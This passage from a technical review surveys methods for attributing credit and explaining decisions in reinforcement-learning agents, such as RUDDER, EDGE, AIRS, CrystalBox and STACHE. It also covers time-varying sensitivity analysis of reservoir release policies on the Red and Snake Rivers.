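| Plain gradient | 0.00 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.00 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| Dynamask | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.00 |
| FIT | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| WinIT | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

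ShapTime clearly credits x₁ with an effect that runs entirely through x₂. The evidence against TS-MULE is weak, because it is a score of only 0.01, and the paper counts the same score from Dynamask as a success in model B. KernelSHAP and the gradient methods pass on model A but fail on model C, because they use combinations of x₁ and x₂ that never occur in the data. FIT and WinIT avoid both errors by replacing a missing measurement with one that is plausible given the rest, but they miss the real direct effect in model B.

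Model A ignores x₁, so changing x₁ alone can't affect the forecast, and SHAP gives x₁ no credit if it draws missing values independently. SHAP does credit x₁ in its other usual form, which preserves the link between the two measurements. The paper argues that both forms would credit x₁, but its own KernelSHAP result contradicts this for the independent form.

A score of zero for x₁ is correct if the question is which inputs the model uses directly. But if x₁ is a decision and x₂ is its consequence, that zero is what Arjona-Medina and colleagues call explaining away. They treat it as an error, while the 2026 paper requires it. The early step's direct effect is zero but its total effect is not, and a single score can't represent both.

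### Credit from outside knowledge

Most recent work on credit assignment concerns language models. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026) surveys 69 papers from January 2024 to July 2026, 56 of which propose a method for assigning credit. A model that reasons toward one answer may write from 500 to more than 30,000 tokens. An agent that uses tools may take 10 to 100 turns or more and use 100,000 to 500,000 tokens, often with a single reward at the end. Common training methods give every token in such a run the same credit, so a wrong tool call at turn 3 gets as much credit as the dozens of sensible ones after it.

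RUDDER has to learn from many episodes which events matter. Corcoll, Wei and Gilligan-Lee (2026), in *Beyond Temporal Proximity*, use a language model that already knows a good deal about how the world works. Their method, Explanatory World Models, has Claude Sonnet 4.5 read a recorded episode and name, for each outcome, the earlier events that contributed to it, with a weight for each. A simple program then moves the reward:

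1. Take the reward away from the step where it arrived.
2. Divide it among the events named as causes, in proportion to their weights.
3. If those events have named causes of their own, pass their shares further back in the same way, up to a chosen depth.

Dividing the reward among steps does not change the total. In one episode of Crafter, a survival game, the agent earned 4 points for collecting wood, making a wooden sword and collecting stone. At depth one, the 4 points move from the end of the episode to those three achievements. At depth two, some of the reward also goes to earlier steps that made them possible, such as placing a table and making a pickaxe.

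When Corcoll and colleagues delayed all the rewards in Crafter until the end of the episode, PPO did little better than random play. They also compared their method, Explanatory World Models, with LaRe, which uses a language model to design a reward signal. The two scored about the same in episodes of up to 150 steps, but with up to 1,000 steps Explanatory World Models scored about twice as high. In WordCraft, where an agent combines ingredients into new items, all the methods solved two-step recipes, but only Explanatory World Models solved three-step recipes. It did nearly as well on these as a version that was given the true recipes, which is good evidence that the language model identified the right causes, at least in games that resemble things described in its training data.

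Passing a reward back to earlier steps can remove the incentive to take later ones. In the key-and-door example, the reward arrives when the door opens. If the language model identifies the key as the only cause, the key gets the whole reward and opening the door gets none. Many training methods evaluate an action only by the rewards that come with or after it, so an agent trained that way would have no reason to open the door. RUDDER's differences avoid this because the reward at each step depends only on what has happened by then. In their comparisons on Crafter, Corcoll and colleagues used a depth of one, which leaves the reward with the achievements.

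The tests on recommendation systems in Explanatory World Models are harder to interpret. In a simulation based on the KuaiRand video dataset, viewers leave after too many similar videos. A standard agent earned 3.8 points per session, an agent given the language model's inferred rule for when viewers leave earned 13.2, and one given the true rule earned 15.7. The inferred rule was useful, but the agent used it to block videos, so the test has little to do with dividing a reward. The gain came entirely from longer sessions, as the average reward per video fell slightly.

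A recommender at a large streaming service was trained with a reward equal to the number of later events that a language model linked to each recommendation. It reproduced recommendations from a held-out log 3.75 times as often as the baseline did. The log covers only what an earlier system recommended, so it can't show how users would have responded to other recommendations.

Outside knowledge can also come from human experts. In *Causal DAG-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Long-Term Physical Activity Maintenance*, Liu, Cho and colleagues (2026) designed a system for a nine-month health trial due to start in autumn 2026. An app decides twice a day, six days a week, whether to suggest physical activity, so twelve decisions share a single reward, which is a weekly survey of how participants feel about exercise.

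Experts drew a diagram of how a suggestion might affect that feeling, for example through the number of steps a person takes in the next four hours. One version of the system uses these intermediate measurements to divide the weekly reward among the twelve decisions. The diagram also includes a slower, harmful route, in which too many suggestions make the app seem less useful and affect the survey a week later. If the experts have left out an important route, the system won't account for it.

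### Rewards based on attention

A cheaper approach uses the agent's own network. Language models compute attention weights, which determine how much each earlier piece of text feeds into the next one. *ATTNSR* (2026) converts these weights into rewards for an agent's steps. The final step gets a relevance of 1. Working backwards, each earlier step k gets

aₖ = 0.85 × Σ aⱼ Gⱼₖ, summed over all later steps j,

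where Gⱼₖ is the attention from step j to step k. After a correction that favours older steps, the method combines the results from six layers of the network into shares pₖ that sum to 1. Step k then gets an extra reward of

0.25 × C × (R − R̄) × pₖ,

where R is the episode's reward, R̄ a running average over recent training, and C a number between 0 and 1 that is higher when the attention is concentrated and the layers agree. Relevant steps gain when an episode goes better than average and lose when it goes worse.

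On ALFWorld, a set of text-based household tasks, this raised a 7-billion-parameter model's success rate from 91.2% with PPO alone (250 of 274 tasks) to 97.1% (266 tasks). A control that simply gave later steps more of the extra reward reached 92.3%, but it also left out C, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of attention. A rival method that uses a language model as a judge solved 265 tasks.

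The gains were smaller on other tasks. On ScienceWorld, a set of simulated science tasks, the average score rose from 44.5% to 46.4% and the agent took 29.9% fewer steps, but the improvement in its success rate was not significant after correction for multiple tests. There was no clear gain on WebShop, an online shopping task with short episodes. All of these comparisons used one training run per method.

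The paper does not treat attention as evidence of cause. It also points out that, unlike RUDDER, *ATTNSR* adds to the return instead of dividing it, so the best policy may change.

### When credit is causal

A method can improve training without measuring what each step caused. Zhang describes when a test can measure this. The tester restores the exact state before a step and runs the episode forward twice, once with the original action and once with an alternative. If everything after that action follows the same rules in both runs, the average difference in return is an unbiased estimate of the step's effect relative to the alternative.

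For language-model agents, restoring the state is often the hard part. Feeding the same text back into the model doesn't restore files the agent has changed or a web page that has since been updated. Zhang examined 42 of the methods in detail. Nineteen addressed the difficulty of replaying a run, and ten addressed relevant information missing from the record. The most common concern, in 32 of them, was that it is hard to check whether an intermediate step was correct.

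Without reruns, you may not be able to tell from a log whether a step helped or hurt. Suppose an agent chooses between actions 0 and 1 by copying a hidden coin flip, and it always succeeds. This could happen if action 1 always works and action 0 works only when the coin shows 0, or if action 0 always works and action 1 works only when the coin shows 1. The log looks the same in both cases. But compared with always choosing action 0, always choosing action 1 would raise the success rate by 50 percentage points in the first case and lower it by 50 in the second.

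More episodes of the same kind wouldn't solve the problem. RUDDER avoids it by assuming that the recorded state includes everything relevant. That assumption is reasonable for a small grid world but much less so for an agent working on the open web.

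## Explaining single actions of Atari and video-streaming agents

Atari games are easier to replay than the open web. A researcher can restore a game exactly, change one thing and let the agent play on. Even so, many explanations of game-playing agents are saliency maps, which cover only a single moment of play.

To make a saliency map, a researcher starts with the network's input, usually the last few frames of the game. The network turns these into a score for each possible action. Software then blurs a small patch of the picture, runs the network again and measures how much the scores change. If z(x) is the list of scores for picture x, and xₚ is the same picture with patch p blurred, a simple measure of the patch's saliency is

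S(p) = ‖z(x) − z(xₚ)‖.

Doing this for every patch gives a heat map of the screen. Some versions instead paint over whole objects with the background colour or display a network's attention weights.

Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, surveyed how researchers use saliency maps. Of 90 papers, 11 used the maps as evidence about an agent's behaviour, making 46 claims between them. All 46 claims took the bright areas to be what the agent was focusing on, and 40 went on to explain its behaviour. Only 3 came with further experimental evidence. Some would be hard to test. For example, one claim was that the agent had noticed a diver but mistaken it for an enemy, and it is unclear what observation could disprove this.

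### Changing the game instead of the pixels

Blurring a patch of the screen creates a picture that the game would never show, so the network's response may reveal little about ordinary play. Atrey and colleagues therefore changed the game itself using ToyBox, a version of the Atari games that lets researchers set the position of every object and then draws the screen to match.

Their first test was on Breakout, where the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock out bricks. A gap through the wall of bricks, known as a tunnel, lets the ball reach the top rows. The saliency map was bright around the tunnel, which suggests that the agent has learned to aim at tunnels. If so, the tunnel should stay bright wherever it is. But when Atrey and colleagues moved the bricks sideways, the tunnel became less salient on the left and more salient on the right. Moving the ball and paddle to the left as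 well did not restore the original pattern. The brightness depended heavily on where the tunnel was on the screen. This undermines the map as evidence that the agent aims at tunnels, but the agent might still do so, since the test measured saliency and not where the ball went.

The second test used Amidar, a game similar to Pac-Man. The displayed score was often as salient as the player's character, perhaps because the agent used the score to keep track of where it was in a familiar game. Atrey and colleagues changed the displayed score in four ways. They reset it to zero every few steps, replaced it with random numbers, froze it, or made it count down from 3,000. All four changed how much reward the agent collected, usually because it died early, so the saliency map had correctly marked the score as important to the agent. But the score's saliency hardly changed whether the agent played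 well or badly, and changes in saliency were only weakly correlated with changes in reward (0.04 to 0.27 across the four conditions).

In the third test, Atrey and colleagues found no substantial relationship over 1,000 frames between the saliency of enemies in Amidar and their distance from the player, although enemies had seemed to become more salient as they approached. The best evidence for a relationship came from one of the five enemies, whose saliency had a correlation of −0.28 with its distance. That correlation shrank to −0.03 when the researchers moved the enemies.

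They conclude that saliency maps are useful for suggesting hypotheses but cannot confirm them. They tested their own method on agents without memory, and warn that repeated changes to the game would not work well on agents with memory, a limit that matters for long runs.

### Two similar moments in a video stream

A video service sends each video in chunks a few seconds long, and a controller chooses the picture quality of the next chunk. Higher-quality chunks take longer to arrive, and the video stalls if the viewer's buffer runs out. The controller's reward is a weighted sum that goes up with picture quality and down with stalling and changes in quality.

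*CrystalBox* (Patel, Abdu Jyothi and Narodytska, 2024) describes two moments with similar recent histories. The controller chose medium quality in the first and high quality in the second. The paper uses LIME to explain both the choice the controller made and the one it rejected at each moment. All four explanations listed much the same features: recent chunk sizes, recent transmission times and the buffer. An operator could not tell from them why the controller had acted differently.

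Their alternative, CrystalBox, predicts what each action would lead to. It splits the action value into the parts of the reward:

Q(s, a) = Q_quality(s, a) + Q_changes(s, a) + Q_stalling(s, a).

Each part is the expected future total of one kind of reward. In the first moment, CrystalBox predicted that high quality would lead to more stalling. In the second, it predicted no such penalty, so the choice was based on the better picture.

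Calculating these values exactly would require a model of how the internet connection will behave, which nobody has. Patel and colleagues instead run the controller on replayed recordings of real connections. They start some of these rollouts with an action the controller would not have chosen, so that the data also cover the alternatives. They then train a separate network to predict the three totals from the state and the action.

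On held-out recordings, CrystalBox had smaller prediction errors than two methods that estimate the future by sampling recorded connections. This was true for video streaming and for a controller that sets how fast a computer sends data, and for both the chosen actions and the alternatives. Each prediction took under 10 milliseconds, compared with 50 to 250 for sampling. When used to warn of problems in video streaming, CrystalBox detected most long stalls with few false alarms, while the sampling methods detected none. Sampling was better at detecting large changes in quality but raised more false alarms.

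These tests show that CrystalBox predicts consequences well, but not that the controller chose its action because of them. If the controller made a bad choice, CrystalBox could show that another action would have been better, but it couldn't explain why the controller chose badly. It also doesn't identify which difference between two similar histories made a stall more likely.

Patel and colleagues note that their approach is practical because video streaming gives an informative reward at every step. Predictions are harder to learn when rewards are rare, as in the key-and-door task. But with a good predictor, a developer could ask about the key at step 5 and learn that taking it would lead to a reward at step 105.

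An explanation can also describe where the agent is going. In *Local Explanations for Reinforcement Learning*, Luss, Dhurandhar and Liu (2022) start from the current state and map the states the agent could reach within a fixed number of moves. They group states that the policy is likely to move between, then pick out those that lie on many of the likely routes out of each group. In a building with four rooms, the groups are roughly the rooms and the chosen states are the doors, so the explanation is that the agent is heading for a particular door. They asked people in a user study to predict the policy's behaviour, and report that these explanations helped them understand it better.

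### Actions, predictions and performance

CrystalBox explains an action by a prediction of future reward. Shapley values can instead divide such a prediction among the features of the current state, but the result is easy to mistake for an account of what the agent needs to perform well. Beechey and colleagues therefore define three separate games between the features. When only a set C of the features is known, the value of the game is one of the following:

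- **Action:** the average probability that the agent would choose the action, over the states that match C.
- **Prediction:** the average predicted return over those states.
- **Performance:** the return the agent would actually get if it had to act on C alone whenever it was in this state, and saw everything elsewhere.

Their self-driving car shows the difference. At the first junction, a sign points right and gives the distance as 10 miles. Turning left would be just as good. At the second, the sign points left and gives 2 miles, and turning right would take the car off the map and end the trip. Each turn costs 1 point and reaching the destination earns 10, so the return is 8 from the first junction and 9 from the second. Either part of a sign is enough to tell the car which junction it has reached. Applying the three definitions gives each part of the sign, its direction and its distance,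 these Shapley values:

| Junction | Action taken | Predicted return | Performance |
|---|---|---|---|
| First: right, 10 miles | +0.25 | −0.25 | 0 |
| Second: left, 2 miles | +0.25 | +0.25 | +2.5 |

The predicted return at the first junction gets a negative share because the sign shows that the car is at the junction with the lower return, which is 8, compared with an average of 8.5. But the sign does not make the trip worse. At the second junction, a car that saw nothing would choose at random and get 9 or −1, an average of 4. Seeing the sign raises the average return to 9, and the two parts share the gain of 5.

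*Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* gives an example from noughts and crosses. An agent that plays perfectly against a perfect opponent always draws, so its predicted return is always 0. The Shapley values of that prediction are therefore 0 for every square, even when the opponent has two in a row and the agent has to block. In that position, Shapley values for performance assign credit to the opponent's two marks.

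Extra information can also hurt. Knowing the destination lowers the expected return of a simulated taxi that has yet to collect its passenger. If the taxi doesn't know where the passenger is, knowing the destination makes it more likely to drive straight there, which earns nothing while it is empty.

Measuring a feature's effect on performance can therefore connect it to a much later reward. If the agent in the building could not see the key at step 5, it might leave the key behind and lose the reward at step 105. But the features still belong to one state, so a developer has to know that step 5 is worth examining.

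Performance is also the hardest of the three to compute. With n features there are 2ⁿ sets of features, or 512 for the nine squares of noughts and crosses. Actions and predictions can be explained by averaging values that the agent's networks already produce, but explaining performance requires working out the return of an agent with altered behaviour, separately for every state and every set of features. *Approximating Shapley Explanations in Reinforcement Learning* (Beechey and Şimşek, 2025) reduces the work by training a single network that takes both the state being explained and the set of known features as inputs, so that what it learns about one case can help with the others.

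### Scoring whole steps

To know which step to examine, a developer needs a score for each step of an episode. *EDGE*, a 2021 method by Guo, Wu and colleagues, trains a model to predict an episode's final reward from its states and actions. The last part of the model is a weighted sum over the time steps, and the weights serve as the scores. Like RUDDER, EDGE learns from complete episodes, but it explains an already trained agent.

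Guo and colleagues check the scores by intervening:

1. Replay a recorded episode up to the longest unbroken run of high-scoring steps.
2. Replace the agent's actions in that run with random ones.
3. Let the agent finish the game, and record how much the final reward changes.

A good explanation is a short run of steps that makes a large difference to the outcome. Because the agent can respond afterwards, the test measures a total effect. Unlike RUDDER's shares, it can therefore identify a step such as taking the key even when the agent was certain to take it.

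In Pong and two simulated contests between robots, EDGE did better on this test than RUDDER, saliency methods and two kinds of network with built-in explanations. In a further test, Guo and colleagues found the 30 steps that were most often critical in 2,000 winning episodes, then made the agent act randomly at those steps in new games. They also tried to repair the agent by replaying lost games with random actions at critical steps and remembering the actions that led to a win. The table shows the change in the agent's win rate, in percentage points.

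| Game | Random actions at steps chosen by EDGE | At steps chosen by other methods | Repair using EDGE | Repair using other methods |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | −65 | −20 to −30 | +2.8 | −3.7 to +1.9 |
| Runner against blocker | −35 | −29 to −34 | +2.9 | +0.4 to +1.8 |
| Kicker against defender | −43 | −7 to −41 | +1.2 | +0.6 to +1.2 |

EDGE found much more damaging steps than every other method only in Pong. The repairs barely helped, probably because one can know where a game was lost without knowing what the agent should have done.

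In its standard form, EDGE also gives each time step the same weight in every episode. This can work when games follow a similar schedule, but not when one agent finds the key at step 5 and another at step 12. Yu, Guo and colleagues, in *AIRS*, let the weights depend on the episode. If xₜ summarises the episode up to step t, their model predicts the final reward as

R ≈ Σ θ(xₜ) g(xₜ) + b,

where θ and g are neural networks, b is a constant and the size of θ(xₜ) is the step's score.

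Yu and colleagues tested AIRS on a simulated car and three security tasks. They replaced the actions at the highest-scoring steps with random ones, did the same at randomly chosen steps, and divided the first change in reward by the second. A ratio above 1 means the explanation is better than chance. AIRS had the highest ratio in every task, though its lead was sometimes small. When they replaced many actions at once, up to 6 steps in one task and 30% of the steps in driving, the ratio fell below 1 for every method. They suggest that a long stretch of random actions ends an episode early wherever it occurs, so the test only works for short stretches.

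A high score also does not show whether the agent acted well or badly. In a cryptocurrency-mining task, Yu and colleagues took the five states AIRS selected most often and made the agent change its action in each. Its average reward rose for two states and fell for three. In the driving task, they retrained the car on the steps AIRS had selected, and its success rate rose from 80% to 100%. But they compared it only with the car before retraining, so some of the gain may have come from the extra training itself.

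The most convincing result came from a Microsoft simulator in which an agent learns to take over a computer network. In one failed episode, the agent kept attacking machines it already controlled. AIRS picked out a step in the middle of the episode, and when Yu and colleagues replaced the action there with a random one, the agent went on to take over the whole network. This led them to two flaws in the reward, which did not penalize wasted time and let the agent earn points by attacking machines it already controlled. Correcting both flaws, which Microsoft acknowledged, raised the agent's success rate from 89.3% to 99.7% on one network layout and from 80.5% to 92.5% on another.

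### Finding the exact changes that flip an action

Local explanation works best when someone asks about a particular action and the state has clear parts. *STACHE* (Elashkin and Grumberg, 2025) finds the smallest changes to a state that would make the agent act differently. It measures the size of a change by adding the differences in numerical features, such as position, plus 1 for each categorical feature that changes, such as a passenger's location.

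The search starts from the state in question and works outwards:

1. Ask the policy what it would do in each state one small change away.
2. If the action is the same, add that state to the "robustness region" and examine its neighbours in turn.
3. If the action is different, record the state and go no further in that direction.
4. When the search ends, keep the recorded states that are closest to the start.

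Unlike LIME, STACHE asks the policy directly instead of approximating it, so its answers are exact for that policy.

Elashkin and Grumberg tried this on the simulated taxi at several stages of training. When the fully trained taxi was picking up a passenger, the robustness region had only 3 states, differing only in the passenger's destination. Moving the taxi or the passenger one place changed the action, as it should. When the taxi was driving south towards a passenger, the region had 125 states. A half-trained taxi in the same position drove north, away from the passenger, and any small change to the state altered its action. A small region can therefore mean that the agent is either precise or confused, and someone who knows the task has to judge which.

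On a small grid where an agent has to reach a goal, STACHE revealed cases in which the agent would steer into a wall if it were facing a different way. Ordinary evaluation had missed this fault because average reward covers only the situations that arise during testing. STACHE also examines states the agent may never have visited, so some of the faults it finds may never occur in practice.

The method needs a state made up of discrete, meaningful features. The search also takes longer as the region grows, so Elashkin and Grumberg offer a shorter version that stops at the nearest changes. They hope to extend the method from single states to whole trajectories.

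### Simple copies of an agent

Some researchers explain an agent by training a simpler model to copy it. In *ReShap*, Qian, Guo and Zhao (2026) recorded the actions of trained agents over 1,000 episodes per game, then fitted decision trees and regressions to them. In Ms. Pac-Man, the trees earned almost exactly the same return as two of the original agents.

Copying an agent's single actions accurately did not guarantee a good return over a whole episode. For one spacecraft-landing agent, a decision tree chose the same action in 78% of states and a logistic regression in 73%, but the tree earned only 46% of the agent's return, while the regression earned 198%. The actions on which a copy differs may be the ones that matter most, and each one changes the states that follow. Learned simulators can likewise predict single steps accurately but produce bad rollouts.

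Qian and colleagues also ran a study in which 50 people saw moments from Ms. Pac-Man together with the decision tree and had to work out which action the tree would choose. This measures whether people can follow the tree, not whether they understand the original agent. The tree's rules are hard to interpret because they refer to numbered features that a neural network extracted from the screen. Qian and colleagues list giving those features a clear meaning as future work.

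### Which question each method answers

Suppose a developer applied these methods to the agent that took the key at step 5 and opened the door at step 105. As before, assume that an agent in the door room is equally likely to have the key or not.

| Question | Method | Likely answer |
|---|---|---|
| Which inputs affect this action? | Saliency map or LIME | has_key |
| What is the smallest change that would alter it? | STACHE | Changing has_key from 1 to 0 |
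| What would each action lead to? | CrystalBox | A reward of 1 for opening the door, 0 for walking past |
| How much does a feature help the agent perform? | Shapley values for performance | has_key adds 0.5 to the expected reward |
| Which steps did the result depend on? | EDGE or AIRS | Steps 5 and 105, if the model has learned the link |

Only EDGE and AIRS could identify step 5 without the developer choosing it first. Even they might miss it, because the state at the door includes has_key, which can explain away step 5. The developer could check by intervening at step 5.

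## Dam release rules and sensitivity that changes over time

A reservoir is about as simple as a system with a long memory can be. Its state is mainly the amount of water it holds, and each day's storage follows from the last:

storage tomorrow = storage today + inflow − release.

Releasing water from a dam in April leaves less for farmers who may need it in July, but keeping it leaves less room for a flood that may come in June, so nobody can tell from the April release alone whether it was a mistake.

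The long products of Jacobians are unusually simple here. If the release doesn't depend on storage, an extra cubic metre stored today is still there tomorrow, so every factor is exactly 1. Operators usually release more when they have more water, so the extra amount shrinks over time. With a rule that releases 1% of the stored water each day, 37% of an extra cubic metre remains after 100 days. If the reservoir fills up, the difference in storage disappears because any excess goes over the spillway.

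### Policies for the Red River

Four major reservoirs in Vietnam's Red River basin protect Hanoi from floods, generate electricity and supply water to farms and cities. These purposes conflict because full reservoirs help generate power and supply water in the dry season but leave no room for monsoon floodwater.

Quinn, Reed and colleagues (2019), in *What Is Controlling Our Control Rules?*, designed release policies for them by evolutionary multi-objective direct policy search. The method works roughly like this:

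1. Write the policy as a flexible formula that turns current information into releases.
2. Choose values for the formula's parameters, simulate the reservoirs, and score the policy on each objective.
3. Keep the parameter values that did best, combine and alter them at random, and simulate again.
4. Stop when the search has a set of policies that it can't improve on one objective without making them worse on another.

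Like the black-box estimates for simulated robots, this search never differentiates the simulator, so it has no long products to explode or vanish.

*Curses, Tradeoffs, and Scalable Management* (2015) tested the method on Hoa Binh, one of the four reservoirs, and found that policies built from radial basis functions were more effective than neural networks. A radial basis function is a bell-shaped bump that is highest when the inputs x are close to its centre c. The release is a weighted sum of such bumps:

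u(x) = Σₖ wₖ exp( −Σⱼ (xⱼ − cₖⱼ)² / bₖⱼ² ),

where the search adjusts the weights w, the centres c and the widths b.

The Vietnamese government's guidelines are a sequence of if-then-else rules. Quinn and colleagues' policies used the same information and did better on every objective. Water managers still tend to prefer simple fixed rules because they can follow the reasoning. They also have some reason to be wary of optimisation, since policies designed to minimise expected flood damage on this river can increase the risk of a catastrophic flood to produce more hydropower.

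### What moves the release on a given day

To make the policies easier to understand, Quinn and colleagues measured how sensitive the releases are to each piece of information and how this changes over time. The Reed Group's *Time-Varying Sensitivity Analysis*, a tutorial that uses the Red River as its example, describes its analysis as local and variance-based. An index of this kind combines the slope of the policy with the spread of its inputs. If the inputs vary independently and the policy is nearly linear over their usual range, input i accounts for about

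(∂u/∂xᵢ)² Var(xᵢ) / Σⱼ (∂u/∂xⱼ)² Var(xⱼ)

of the variation in that day's release.

For illustration, suppose the release rises by 0.1 units for each extra unit of storage and by 0.5 for each extra unit of forecast inflow. In the dry season, storage has a standard deviation of 100 units and the forecast has one of 10. The two terms are (0.1 × 100)² = 100 and (0.5 × 10)² = 25, so storage accounts for 80% of the variation. If the forecast's standard deviation rises to 60 in the monsoon, its term becomes 900 and its share 90%, although the policy is exactly the same. (Real storages and inflows are correlated, because a wet year fills every reservoir at once. The formula then needs extra terms that belong to no single input.)

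Quinn and colleagues found that the sensitivities differed considerably between policies, depending on how each policy balanced the conflicting objectives, so no single list of the most important information applies to running these dams. They also argue that their policies do better because the policies adapt and coordinate their use of information as conditions change. The sensitivities are consistent with that explanation, but they describe how a policy behaves and can't show on their own why it scores well.

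Measuring local sensitivity at many points can give a much wider view of a model. Rakovec, Hill and colleagues (2014) took derivatives throughout the parameter ranges of hydrological models and studied how the results were distributed. *From maps to movies* (2013) tracked the sensitivities of a watershed model almost continuously through time, so analysts no longer had to decide in advance which storms or dry spells to examine.

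A measurement of today's release treats today's storage as given, so it assigns no share to the earlier releases that determined that storage, and repeating the measurement does not change this. In the same way, has_key hid the agent's decision to take the key. In both cases, the analyst has to intervene on the earlier step. A software package distributed by the R Project defines a similar sensitivity, based on a very brief change to one parameter at time t in a model with a reward.

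### When forecasts are useful

Researchers have also used time-varying sensitivity to study forecasts at the Conowingo Dam, on the lower Susquehanna River in the United States. They compared a policy that emphasised hydropower with one that emphasised the environment, and found that the value of inflow forecasts depended heavily on the objective. That value could fall to zero when limits on the water level or the spillway prevented operators from acting on the forecast, particularly in extreme events. A forecast that is no help on the day of a flood may still have been valuable a week earlier, when operators could make room in the reservoir.

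Longer forecasts allow more time to act but are less accurate. *Reinforcement learning of multi-timescale forecast information for designing operating policies* (Zanutto, Ficchì and colleagues, 2025) presents a method that learns which forecasts to use while it designs the release policy. With the forecasts now available to operators, the method tended to select the more accurate short-range ones, even though extended-range forecasts would ideally be more informative.

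### Upstream rules on the Snake River

In large hydrological models, each reservoir's release rule usually depends on its own storage and not on other reservoirs. Rougé, Reed and colleagues (2021), in *Coordination and control*, examined the effects of such rules in a model of the Upper Snake River, in Wyoming and Idaho, which has 128 reservoirs.

The model's rule keeps releases low until storage reaches a reference level, then raises them quickly as the reservoir fills. It has seven parameters, including the reference storage, the release at that storage and a seasonal setting for irrigation. Rougé and colleagues varied each parameter by up to 10% either way, in all reservoirs at once, and applied Morris screening from 50 starting points. This took 400 runs covering 2009 to 2016, each lasting about seven hours. For each date, they averaged the elementary effects with their signs. Unlike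 μ∗, this average shows whether a parameter raises or lowers the flow, but effects in opposite directions can cancel out.

At Jackson Lake, the furthest upstream of the five reservoirs on the main river, the same three parameters dominated storage year after year. Their effects on daily releases were weaker and less regular. Storage adds up the daily differences in release, while a higher release today leaves less water to release later.

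During the 2011 snowmelt, raising the reference storage sharply increased releases in late May. The higher setting had made the rule hold back more water earlier, so the lake filled sooner and could no longer absorb the meltwater. The direct effect on the release, with storage held fixed, was negative, but the total effect some weeks later was positive, so testing the rule one day at a time would have given the wrong sign for the total effect.

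Minidoka, the fourth reservoir along the river, is much smaller. From May to October 2013, its releases depended strongly on the irrigation setting, which isn't part of Minidoka's own rule. At the end of April, its storage rose with the reference release. Releasing more water should have lowered storage, but extra water was coming from upstream. Rougé and colleagues conclude that upstream releases increasingly mask the influence of downstream rules, so Minidoka's rule can't sensibly be calibrated by itself.

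They had to infer this from the signs and from the irrigation setting, because they changed each parameter in all 128 reservoirs at once. Varying each reservoir separately would have measured the upstream influence directly but taken roughly a hundred times as many runs.

### What 400 simulations left out

The real operators behaved differently from the model in all 400 runs. In 2011, snow measurements pointed to a heavy melt, so the operators began to empty Palisades, the next reservoir after Jackson Lake, at the end of March. They began to empty Jackson Lake in early April and released more than four times the normal amount that month, though the lake had about as much water available as in most other years. Judged by the lake's storage alone, this would have looked like a mistake. In the simulations, both reservoirs were full before the end of May, and a flood followed.

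In the dry summers of 2012 and 2013, operators sent extra water down to American Falls, the large reservoir just above Minidoka. They drew it from Palisades in 2012 and, because Palisades had not recovered, from Jackson Lake in 2013. The model often left American Falls empty while Palisades and Jackson Lake were nearly full.

Rougé and colleagues then added simple coordination between the simulated reservoirs. For the flood, they started releasing water in late March and made Jackson Lake's releases depend on how full Palisades was. For the drought, they released an extra 50 cubic metres per second from the upstream reservoirs in summer, as long as those reservoirs were more than 20% full.

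| Outcome | What happened | Independent rules | With coordination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peak release from Palisades, 2011 | under 700 m³/s | about 1,600 m³/s | less than half as high |
| American Falls runs empty, 2012 | no | in every run | in no run |
| American Falls runs empty, 2013 | no | in nearly half the runs | in no run |

Coordination was therefore enough to prevent both the false flood and the false shortages. The test was somewhat easy to pass, because Rougé and colleagues based the added rules on what operators had done in those same events. It also doesn't rule out other errors in the model.

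Morris screening alone could not have found the missing decision. It is a global method, but it covers only the range of inputs that the analyst chooses. No setting of the seven parameters makes a reservoir's March releases depend on the snow upstream or the space left in the reservoir downstream.

### Comparing one date with another

Rougé and colleagues divided each effect by the largest effect of any parameter on any date, so values in April and August are comparable. Sobol' indices computed separately for each date can't be compared this way, because each is a share of that date's variance. Alexanderian, Gremaud and Smith (2017) point out in *Variance-based sensitivity analysis for time-dependent processes* that a large share of a tiny variance can look more important than a small share of a huge one. Treating the dates separately also ignores how outputs at different times are related.

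Their generalised index adds up the variance over the whole run before dividing:

Sᵢ = ∫ Dᵢ(t) dt / ∫ D(t) dt,

where D(t) is the variance of the output at time t and Dᵢ(t) is the part that involves input i, including its interactions. This is the same as averaging the separate total indices with more weight on times when the output varies more. Suppose an input accounts for 1% of a variance of 100,000 in one week and 90% of a variance of 1 in another. The plain average of its shares is 45.5%, but its generalised index is 1.0%.

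Alexanderian and colleagues found much the same pattern in a model of a cholera epidemic among 10,000 people over 250 weeks. They varied eight parameters by up to 10% and measured the effect on the number of people infected. The recovery rate and the birth and death rate were the important parameters according to the separate index for the final week. But by then the variance was at most about 1, compared with around 100,000 earlier, when the birth and death rate hardly mattered. That rate was unimportant according to the generalised index, which was high for the recovery rate and three parameters that govern how the bacteria spread and infect people.

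For each index, they then fixed the parameters that were unimportant by that measure and reran the model. The simplified model based on the generalised index reproduced the spread of infections well throughout the epidemic, while the one based on the final-week index did so only as the epidemic settled down. They also proved that the average error from fixing a group of inputs, measured as half the mean squared difference divided by the total variance, equals that group's generalised total index. If the index is 0.01, the chance that the error reaches 0.1 is at most 10%.

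Alexanderian and colleagues call this approach "history-aware", but for a complete run the index would be the same if the dates were shuffled. Their method uses the relationships between dates only to speed up the calculation. To learn whether a release in March affected a flood in June, an analyst would have to make the March release an input and the June flow the output, and an ordinary Sobol' index is then enough. The generalised version also assumes independent inputs, which suits model parameters better than water levels in neighbouring reservoirs.

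### Computation, assumptions and single events

Alexanderian and colleagues computed the indices for the cholera model accurately, using a fast approximation fitted to about 600 runs. Industrial simulators take much longer to run. Jaber, Chabridon and colleagues (2024), in *Sensitivity Analyses of a Multi-Physics Long-Term Clogging Model For Steam Generators*, studied how iron oxide builds up in nuclear power stations over 50 years. They ran their simulator 1,000 times at about five hours per run, which took a week on a computing cluster, then fitted an approximation and computed Sobol' indices over time.

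In the runs, particles of intermediate size led to the most clogging, so a derivative taken near that peak would be close to zero even though size matters over the whole range. But the indices depend on the ranges and probabilities that experts chose for the seven uncertain inputs. In a linear model, for example, doubling an input's range quadruples its contribution to the variance.

The indices also describe the simulator, which may not match the real system. Engineers recently used Sobol' analysis to help calibrate a flood model for Vietnam's Ban Chat reservoir, and the model's peak flows were still off by 10% in the main flood season and 16% late in the season.

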